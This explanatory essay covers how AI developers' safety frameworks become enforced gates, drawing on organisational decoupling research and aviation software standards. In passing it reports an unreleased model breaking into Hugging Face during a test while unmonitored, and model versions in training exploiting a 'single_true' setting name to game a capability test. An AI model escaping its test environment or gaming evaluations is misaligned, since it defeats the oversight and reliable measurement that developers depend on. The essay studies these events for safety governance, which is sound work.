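# How written AI safety policies become enforced gates in engineering workflows

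## What a safety policy asks for and what a gate is

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the severe dangers its models might pose, sets the level of ability at which each danger becomes serious, and lists the safeguards it will have in place by the time its models reach those levels. These dangers include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

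*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a typical safety framework, in which the company works out how its systems could cause a catastrophe, chooses tests that would reveal the dangerous abilities, matches safeguards to the possible results, and explains how it will hold itself to these commitments. There is no common standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own level.

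Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that the number more than doubled during that year. Twenty companies had promised one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four afterwards. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that signed and have published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

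A safety framework may contain nothing that would stop work. All twelve in METR's comparison include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Cohere's sets no conditions for either. Only seven include a promise to test hard enough to reveal everything a model can do. Without such testing, finding no dangerous capability is weak evidence that the model lacks one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

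Those grades rate documents, and the quality of a company's document may not show whether the company would stop a dangerous release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also considered what companies did, and saw a persistent gap between that and what they had published. Several developers have since issued fuller texts. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these had "weak teeth", as some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

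### Who writes the policy and who carries it out

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, helps write the policy, interprets it and is in charge of putting it into practice. The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

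OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

The people lower down who launch training runs, build the tests and release finished models to customers have to carry out the policy, but it gives them little instruction. Anthropic's policy mentions ordinary staff mainly as readers of reports and as people who may report a breach. Alaga and colleagues grade frameworks on seven criteria, one of which, "empowerment", is whether the people who implement the framework have the power to do so.

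A company can change who is responsible for carrying out a safety policy without changing the policy's text. OpenAI dissolved the team that owned its Preparedness Framework in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that Google had arranged to move about 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models from DeepMind to the unit that deals with public policy and governments. Neither change proves that the testing got worse.

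### Where in a model's life a gate could stand

A gate is a point in a workflow that work cannot pass until someone shows that a stated condition holds. A developer can place gates at many points in its work on a frontier model, which is a model at the leading edge of general ability. Most of these points come before the public has heard of the model.

Training begins with a long run in which the model learns to predict text. During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Staff then start to use the model inside the company, often as an agent that writes and runs code. The company later releases the model, perhaps to selected customers first, and continues to update it, so the model in use is no longer exactly the one that was tested. A gate could be placed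 before the first run, at any checkpoint, between the two kinds of training, before internal use, before each expansion of access, and before each update.

Policies focus mainly on release, but events in 2026 showed that models also need safeguards before then. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues sorted technical safeguards into training, product deployment and monitoring after deployment, with no separate stage for a company's use of its own unreleased model. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. A release gate could not have caught this because the model had not reached release. OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, that it needed safeguards at every stage of training. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a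 model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the gate furthest upstream, in the middle of training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this requirement.

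The rules are still loosest for internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is a model that gets around human oversight. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed before. This is a deadline rather than a gate, because the model can stay in use the whole time. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve relevant deployment decisions is closer to a gate, though its force depends on which decisions count as relevant.

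A model can be released in stages. On September 30, 2026, Google gave its new Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A staged release can have two gates, one before the restricted group gets access and another before everyone else does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment under the company's safety framework, so the evidence is tied to a particular model. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule, and adds an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed in public. Deciding whether a model meets that condition is itself a small gate, because someone has to judge what counts as significant.

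### The five parts of a gate

Suppose a company resolves that dangerous models will not ship. To turn the resolution into a gate, it has to settle five things.

1. The condition: what must be true before the work moves on.
2. The evidence: which tests or records would show it, on which version of the model, and how fresh they must be.
3. The decider: the person, body or program that looks at the evidence and answers yes or no.
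4. The default: what happens if the evidence is late, missing or unclear.
5. The exception rule: who may let work through although the condition is not met, and what record they must leave. Such a recorded permission is a waiver.

In its framework, OpenAI pledges to "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks they pose are "sufficiently minimized". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. The pledge is firm for a policy commitment, but it still leaves a good deal open.

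| Part | What the sentence supplies | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | For any model at the High level, risks "sufficiently minimized" | How much is sufficient |
| Evidence | Nothing | The tests, the version tested, the date |
| Decider | "We" | Which person or body |
| Default | No deployment once a model has reached High | What happens while nobody knows whether it has |
| Exception rule | Nothing | Who may grant a waiver, and on what grounds |

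Other passages in the framework fill some of the sentence's gaps. The framework defines High for each danger (in biology, roughly, real help to a novice in making a known threat), and the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership make the decision between them. It is harder to settle what evidence is needed and what "sufficiently" means, because both require a test with a pass mark.

The most worrying blank is the default. Read literally, the sentence blocks a model that has reached the threshold. An untested or badly tested model has not been shown to reach it, so the sentence lets that model through.

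In early August 2026, OpenAI staff ran internal evaluations of Astra, a model then in development, and concluded that they could not rule out cyber abilities at Critical, the level above High. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company treated this uncertainty as reason enough to act and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

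Nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in remarks reported by The Next Web. The mistaken belief that this model was weak was treated as clearance, whereas doubt about Astra was treated as a sign of danger. With a written default, someone would at least have to choose between these two approaches in advance.

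The damage from a missing exception rule is harder to notice. Deadlines slip and tests break in any engineering organization, and people will let work through when that happens. Without a rule, they do it by saying nothing or by reinterpreting the condition, and a year later nobody can say how often it happened.

### Advice, procedure, technical block

Two gates with identical wording can differ in how hard they are to bypass. The weakest kind is advice, which people may ignore without breaking any rule. A procedure is mandatory, but people can still break the rule and skip it. A technical block is software that prevents the next step.

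A policy's verbs give a first indication of how strong it is. In METR's excerpts, xAI sets out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Companies can also weaken their commitments later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since the rewrite of February 2026, the policy has presented the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it cannot commit to following alone. The company's own safety roadmap consists of goals that are "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress on them in public.

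In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) expected the change to upset some readers and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He is right, and this weakens the older promise in retrospect. But the older version was still more binding, because a company that has to rewrite a commitment in public before breaking it faces an obstacle that it wouldn't face with a recommendation.

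Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows how a procedure works under ordinary pressure. The policy's web page, a running log (Anthropic, 2026), lists four shortfalls. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Testers had replaced a set of placeholder tasks without updating the policy, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it extended the limit to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. That reasoning is plausible, and few companies publish such a list. But Anthropic was assessing its own compliance, and it does not report that any work stopped on the day the limit passed.

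The same page describes security controls that Anthropic was planning in October 2024. These would block prohibited actions, so an engineer in a hurry could not break a rule by forgetting it. With binary authorization, a computer runs only software that the company has approved. With multi-party authorization, one employee cannot access the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without another's approval. These controls protect the weights from theft, but they do not address whether a model is too dangerous to release. A similar control for dangerous abilities would block a model's release unless there was a valid record of the required tests.

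Even a block depends on people, since whoever administers the software can switch it off. Whether a rule is a procedure or a block can also depend on an engineering detail. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring samples every token (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. The rule is a block if the training software will not start a run with the monitor off. Otherwise it is a procedure, which a team short of computing power has reason to skip.

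A strong gate is also not necessarily an effective one. Alaga and colleagues distinguish "adherence", whether a company will follow its framework, from "effectiveness", whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company did. Sociologists study both failures as decoupling, the gap between an organization's formal rules and what it does or achieves. Software enforces a condition as written, including any mistakes. If the test behind a block is too easy, every model passes, and the people downstream may become less careful because they see a clean record. A careful adviser whose advice managers usually follow could do more for safety than such a block. The two questions are therefore what turns a policy from advice into a procedure or a block, and whether the models that pass the stronger gate are any safer as a result.

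## Why organizations adopt policies they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so much formal structure if it often fails to steer their work. Formal structure means the departments, job titles, programs and written policies that are supposed to fit an organization's activities together. Researchers who watched organizations up close kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented, though the standard theory was that organizations build formal structure because it coordinates complicated work well.

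Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt much of their formal structure because other people expect it. Many people share beliefs about how a responsible organization behaves, such as that it has a safety department and keeps its accounts in the approved way. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people accept them without checking whether they work in the case at hand, though the beliefs may be true. The expected structure makes an organization look careful rather than negligent, so investors, courts and its own staff support it more readily. A No Smoking sign protects a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it, and economic forecasts can reassure investors who never read them.

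Adopted rules can conflict with the work. They cost money and may add nothing to output. They are general, while the work is full of odd cases, and rules that come from different audiences can contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and thought all of them poor. An organization can refuse the rules, but then it loses the support that came with them. It can follow them to the letter and cut off the outside dealings they interfere with, but eventually everyone notices that nothing works. It can admit openly that the rules don't fit, but that destroys their value. Or it can promise reform, but then it concedes that its present arrangements are not legitimate.

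Organizations often keep their formal rules but let daily work depart from them, which is called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't supervise them closely. They keep goals vague and measure activity instead of results, so a hospital reports how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured. Inspection becomes a ritual because a real inspection would document the gap between the rules and the work. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and accrediting agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since that is more comfortable for them too.

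Some organizations cannot keep ignoring their own policies. A car company that doesn't follow its quality rules will eventually suffer for it because buyers can examine the car, but nobody can examine a high school graduate in the same way. Meyer and Rowan considered research and development units similar to schools in this respect, because their methods are uncertain and their output is hard to appraise. A developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release is also harder to check than the quality of a car.

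An organization can adopt a policy it doesn't follow without anyone being dishonest, so looking for dishonesty is a poor way to find such policies. Meyer and Rowan thought the displays of confidence were mostly sincere, and that staff who believed in their organization worked hard behind the scenes to make things work. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) found support for this in 17 firms that were matched by industry and region but carried out their social responsibility policies differently. From 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outside stakeholders, they concluded that a gap between policy and practice can open without any manager intending it, as a by-product of attempts to learn in complex and inconsistent conditions.

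Meyer and Rowan's 1977 argument explains why a gap between policy and practice is likely in a whole class of organizations, but it only partly explains why some gates bind. Two companies under the same pressure can behave quite differently, and the argument gives little help in predicting which will follow its policy.

### Two different gaps

Alaga and colleagues' distinction between adherence and effectiveness has a counterpart in sociology. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) used "policy-practice decoupling" for a failure to follow a policy, and "means-ends decoupling" for a policy that people follow but that doesn't work. An AI company has the first problem if it promises to test for biological weapons risk and skips the test, and the second if it runs the test every time but the test can't detect the risk.

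Organizations are likely to leave a policy unpracticed where outsiders reward its adoption and nobody checks what happens next. Bromley and Powell argued that this was becoming harder to do, since demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to align what they do with what they have written. Where the link between activity and result is obscure, that pressure produces a different gap, between the activity and its intended result. The organization can show that it carried out the activity, but neither it nor its critics can show whether the activity helped.

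They expected three consequences: internal structures grow more complicated, reform never ends, and money and attention drift away from the organization's main purpose. The last is the worst for a safety team, because time spent showing that an uninformative test took place can't be spent finding a better one.

Researchers have studied the second gap much less than the first. As recently as 2024, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* urged scholars of corporate responsibility to shift from studying whether companies carry out their programs to studying what those programs do for society and the environment. The best statistical evidence therefore concerns promises that companies did not keep.

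### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

In a stock buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors, which returns cash to them and leaves managers with less to spend. In the 1980s, American investors wanted signs that executives were under control, and a buyback plan was a good one. The plan states how many shares the company may buy, but it doesn't say when or require the company to buy any.

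Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Those companies adopted 544 plans to buy back their own shares between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a plan was open, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it. This annual figure understates their total purchases, because a plan can run for several years. Over the long run, the companies had bought about 43% of the shares covered by their earlier plans. Companies also adopted executive incentive plans, which were supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to the share price, but never granted any shares under 54% of them.

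Among companies with buyback plans, those with more powerful chief executives bought back fewer shares. Westphal and Zajac measured the chief executive's power over the board with an index based on how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the executive took office, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buyback plans unfulfilled, or if they themselves had earlier adopted an incentive plan and not used it. Both patterns were stronger under a powerful chief executive. Directors and executives seem to learn, from their own experience or that of other companies, that failing to carry out an announced plan does no harm.

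In earlier work on incentive plans, Westphal and Zajac found that the stock market rewarded companies for adopting them whether or not they carried them out. Big institutional investors did little to make companies follow through on stock buybacks. Companies in which they held more stock tended to buy back less of what they had announced, although this result weakened in the fullest version of the statistical model.

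The measured effect of a powerful chief executive was small. A one-step increase on the power index, roughly a standard deviation, was associated with a yearly buyback rate 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 9%. The network effect was larger. Companies tied only to firms that had bought back nothing had a yearly rate about 2 percentage points lower than companies tied only to firms that had completed their buybacks.

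A more basic objection is that a company may have good reasons not to buy back its shares. The finance professor David Ikenberry, in *Study: Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* (2009), accepted that some companies announce buybacks they never plan to make, but he considered such cases rare and most plans economically sound. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and argued that a surprise lawsuit or price war would be no more likely at companies with powerful chief executives. The two views are compatible. Perhaps few companies set out to deceive, but many let a plan lapse because nobody with power over the chief executive insists on it.

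### Responsible Care and the missing sanction

The closest precedent for the AI safety framework is Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands, the public stopped distinguishing between chemical companies. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created the program, with ten principles and six codes that contained more than a hundred management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

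The codes required companies to have programs but set no target for pollution levels. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent in the result with the chief executive's signature. No outsider had to verify it. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did so over the codes in the years that King and Lenox studied in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

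King and Lenox used the federal register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in stricter models that compared each company or facility only with itself over time. The cautious conclusion is that membership brought no detectable improvement, and King and Lenox did not insist that members improved more slowly.

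Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully have pointed to large reductions since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the program probably did not cause the reductions. Such a comparison would be possible for very few AI policies, because there is no public register of dangerous capabilities and almost every frontier developer has a policy.

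King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism, with companies joining for the protection and shirking the effort. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it, because they measured emissions and not whether companies carried out the hundred practices. A company could have adopted every practice in earnest and polluted as much as before. That would be means-ends decoupling, and it would need a different remedy, because sanctions that help against shirking do little to fix a code that requires the wrong things.

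For contrast, they pointed to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier study by Joseph Rees had judged highly successful in reducing accident risk. It had fewer members, and they competed less. A federal regulator also backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs need outside pressure, impartial compliance checks (often by third parties), and a forum for negotiating new rules as conditions change.

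*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines industrial facilities under the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to self-regulation were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were the least likely to follow through. This suggests that surveillance helps when a company already partly intends to keep its commitment, and that commitments obtained from poor performers under pressure are unreliable.

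### What differs inside the organization

Employers under much the same law get different results from their policies, so outside pressure can't be the whole explanation. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002, combining federal records of who held management jobs with a survey of which diversity measures each employer had adopted and when. Training managers to be less biased, and evaluating them on diversity, did least to raise the share of women and Black employees in management. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains came where the employer had made somebody responsible for diversity, through a plan with goals, a committee or dedicated staff. Training also worked better in those workplaces.

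The explanation fits decoupling theory well. A manager who has attended a course returns to other work, and no one asks about the course again unless overseeing the policy is someone's job. The study is observational, and employers who appoint such a person may care more to begin with, but following the same workplaces over three decades at least controls for differences between them that stay constant.

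In *Making Standards Stick*, Sandholtz (2012) compared engineering groups within one company that had adopted the same quality standard, ISO 9000. The standard became part of how engineers worked in one group, while another group complied only on paper.

Both groups had the same chief executive and the same board, so the chief executive's power over the board cannot explain why only one group took the standard seriously. The industry's reputation and the wording of the standard cannot explain it either, since they were also the same for both. The difference came from factors closer to the work, which were who the local managers were, what kind of engineering the group did, how the standard reached the group and how the engineers understood it.

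The same standard can produce procedures that engineers follow or procedures that they ignore. ISO 9000 requires an organization to document its processes, follow the documents and keep records that an auditor can inspect, but it contains little about how to design a product. Engineers can meet these requirements by writing down how careful people in their group already work, then correcting the document as they learn. Following the procedure then takes little extra effort, and a new colleague has a reason to read it. Alternatively, somebody else can write the procedures with the auditor in mind, while the engineers work as before and fill in the records shortly before the audit. An auditor who looks mainly at documents may pass both groups, and both can receive the same certificate.

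A company can adopt a safety framework without changing how its engineers work. Suppose a developer has promised to evaluate each model for cyberattack abilities before release. One team might run the evaluation throughout training and argue about the results every week. Another might give the finished model to a separate group, which writes a report that no engineer reads. Both teams could truthfully tell an outsider that they had evaluated the model. A single grade for the whole company would hide this difference, and so would an interview with its head of safety.

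This is in some tension with the findings on assigned responsibility. A dedicated officer can keep asking others about the policy, or can handle the paperwork so that nobody else has to think about it. The difference probably depends on whether the officer can see the work and delay it, though two contrasting groups in one company are too few to isolate a single cause.

### How a dead policy comes to life

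Decoupling need not be permanent. Sociologists call the reverse process recoupling, and two close studies show how it can happen.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders adopted a formal policy they had no wish to apply. For some time they only kept up the appearance of following it. This took work, so the agency hired people who could do it convincingly, and the people best suited to the job were those who believed in the policy. As these employees grew in number and rose in rank, they began to apply it.

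For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Hallett spent two years in an urban elementary school that had long professed accountability while teachers ran their classrooms much as they pleased. When a new principal enforced accountability, recoupling policy and practice, teachers lost a freedom they had come to regard as part of the job. They called the result "turmoil".

Both studies are of single organizations, and neither shows how often this happens. They do show that closing the gap between policy and practice takes more than better instructions. In the agency, it took a change in who held power. In the school, the policy's content barely changed, but enforcing it upset working arrangements that people had built on the understanding that no one would. A developer that starts to enforce a long-ignored release rule should expect similar disruption, because teams will have planned their schedules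 without allowing for it.

### Can talk pull practice after it?

A gap between words and deeds may also help an organization improve. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that companies whose talk about social responsibility goes beyond their practice may be setting themselves a standard that others can then hold them to. If critics punish every difference between talk and action, companies will learn to promise only what they already do and will lose a source of improvement.

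Tilcsik's agency is a good example for them, because without the insincere policy it would have had no reason to hire the people who later put the policy into practice. There is also some evidence for the danger of punishing talk. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of nonprofit organizations' management practices with five million words from their websites. Professional staff and evaluation kept organizations from embellishing, but ratings led some to play down practices they did have.

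The larger studies give less support to the idea that stating a commitment regularly leads organizations to act on it. Westphal and Zajac found that companies that had adopted incentive plans without carrying them out were less likely to carry out later buyback plans. Over six years, members of Responsible Care showed no sign of catching up with companies that had not committed to its principles.

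An aspirational policy probably changes practice when someone inside the organization has both a reason to quote it and enough standing to be heard. It also helps if the policy is specific. An engineer can hold a manager to "no release without this test", but "we take safety seriously" is compatible with any decision. Outsiders can't tell from the text alone whether a policy is a recent aspiration or a long-standing excuse, so they have to look at what happened to the organization's earlier promises.

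### What the theory predicts for AI labs

None of these studies concerns AI, and the analogy has limits. Westphal and Zajac's explanation depends on executives who dislike what outsiders want from them, but some people at AI companies wrote their safety policies because they were worried themselves. Still, the theory makes several testable predictions.

Meyer and Rowan predicted that in any industry where organizations base their formal structures on shared expectations, those structures would be more alike than the work behind them. The same should be true of published AI safety frameworks. Many of them followed a joint pledge at one summit, so their similarity is poor evidence that the companies test in similar ways.

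Companies will probably be most faithful to the parts of a safety framework that produce documents, and least faithful to the parts that slow them down in a race with competitors. A risk report satisfies an audience without delaying development, whereas a halt to training causes delay without satisfying an audience. This prediction would be wrong if developers regularly missed their reporting deadlines but stopped training runs when their thresholds required it.

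Gates are likely to be weaker where the chief executive can overrule the safety staff and the board hears about it later. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, management ordinarily makes the decision. The buyback results suggest that this matters, though less than one might fear, and that precedent matters too. Once one developer breaks a commitment without penalty, others with close ties to it will probably be more likely to do the same. A company can also close the gap between policy and practice by promising less, as Anthropic partly did in its 2026 rewrite.

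If laws and auditors make it harder to skip safety tests, the next problem will probably be tests that everyone runs but that reveal little. Bromley and Powell would expect safety bureaucracies to grow and companies to revise their policies constantly. Anthropic's policy has reached version 3.4, which fits that prediction, but a company that was learning from its mistakes would also revise often. Checking whether the revisions followed from test results or incidents would distinguish the two explanations.

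Policies are more likely to take effect where developers hire people who believe in them, including staff who promote AI ethics, and give those people senior positions. Dissolving or moving such a team removes the most likely route to bringing practice back in line with policy, even if the developer keeps running every test. A gate that has started to constrain releases should also draw complaints from the people it delays. If a strict new release rule never causes a team to miss a date, either the company's models are comfortably safe or its teams are not applying the rule.

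## Turning policy sentences into tests with a pass mark

A release rule can delay a model only if someone can show that the model has failed it. No model clearly fails OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized", because two careful people can read the same results and disagree about what is sufficient. To turn such a sentence into a gate, a developer has to decide what evidence would count against a model and what result would fail it. Aircraft software engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, but AI companies can copy only the first half of their method.

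### From a hazard to a line of code

Software for airliners generally follows DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the ways each system on the aircraft could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. The worst failure that a piece of software could contribute to determines its level, and the level determines how many objectives its developers must meet.

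| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or slightly more work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

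An objective is something the developers must demonstrate, such as that the code meets its detailed requirements. Independence means that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. Moving from B to A adds only two objectives but raises the number that require independence by twelve.

The core of the method is traceability. Suppose the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, must never deploy in flight. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement: ignore the command to deploy them unless sensors detect weight on the wheels. From that, the team derives low-level requirements precise enough to program from, then writes the code. Every item links to the one it came from, and every test links to the requirement it tests. An auditor can trace a requirement to a test that would fail if the code were wrong, or trace a line of code back to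 the requirement it serves.

Engineers also look for gaps in the tests, using a tool that records which code runs during testing. At Level C the tests must reach every statement in the program. At Level B they must also take every branch of every decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, the engineers have usually missed a test or a requirement, or somebody has added a function that nobody asked for.

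IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses four "safety integrity levels" in much the same way and attaches failure rates to them. At the lowest level, an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act must have less than a one in ten chance of failing when it is needed. At the highest level, the chance must be less than one in 10,000. Engineers can seldom measure such rates for software, so the standard recommends design and testing techniques for it instead, more strongly at the higher levels.

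These schemes depend on rating each hazard correctly at the start, because careful work later can't make up for a wrong rating. Boeing rated a failure of MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on its 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic, and MCAS then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Like the hazard rating in aviation, a capability threshold in an AI safety framework ties the level of care to the size of the danger. But nobody wrote any part of a neural network to meet a requirement, so an auditor can't trace a requirement to the weights that implement it. AI developers can trace a threshold only as far as a test of the model's behavior. That test has to provide the assurance that aviation gets from reviews, coverage checks and many smaller tests.

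### From a capability threshold to a score

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, lays out the chain most fully for biology. The threshold is OpenAI's High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI can't test this directly without asking novices to build a weapon, so it needs a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how, and what currently stops them. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skills, especially unwritten ones, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

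OpenAI tests for this with four sets of questions about laboratory work, and bases the pass marks on how well experts do on them. A high score suggests greater risk, so a model is clear of the threshold if it scores below the mark.

| Test | Mark | Basis for the mark | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
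| Published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. The marks are only "indicative", and the company acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

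On the third test, the result depended on how refusals were counted. Astra declined to answer many of the questions, and its unadjusted score of 63% is comfortably below the mark. But a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and someone who gets around the refusals can get it. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct, which raises Astra's score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation instead. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test. A policy that specifies the test and the pass mark can still leave the result open if it doesn't specify how to count refusals.

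Pass marks are harder to set for abilities that few experts have. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests for Astra and kept one old one. It based the marks for the new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. Astra scored below the mark on all four tests, and came closest on the old one, with 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI also retired two earlier tests. In one of these, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model in training figured out that there was only one, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

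The threat model is the weakest part of this chain. If novices fail for a reason other than the one it assumes, such as poor equipment, a model that scores highly on the questions may add little danger. If there is an easier route that OpenAI hasn't thought of, a model could fall short of every pass mark and still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) acknowledged that experts reasonably disagree about which risks to put first and how new capabilities might cause harm, even in relatively established fields such as biological and chemical weapons.

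It also described a trade-off between kinds of test. Question sets are quick to run but don't closely resemble real misuse. Trials that compare people using the model with people using only a search engine are much more realistic, but they take a long time and need enough participants to give a clear result. Automated tasks suit threats in which the model acts alone, but they need secure, realistic environments that are expensive to build. Expert probing is open-ended and hard to reproduce. Anthropic considered using quick question sets to trigger the slower tests. This seems sensible if the question sets err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers.

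### What fifty failures can show

Some decisions need evidence that a model can't do something. Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. That falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), which is about 0.058. With 95% confidence, then, the model succeeds on at most 5.8% of attempts. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 6%, and is easier to remember.)

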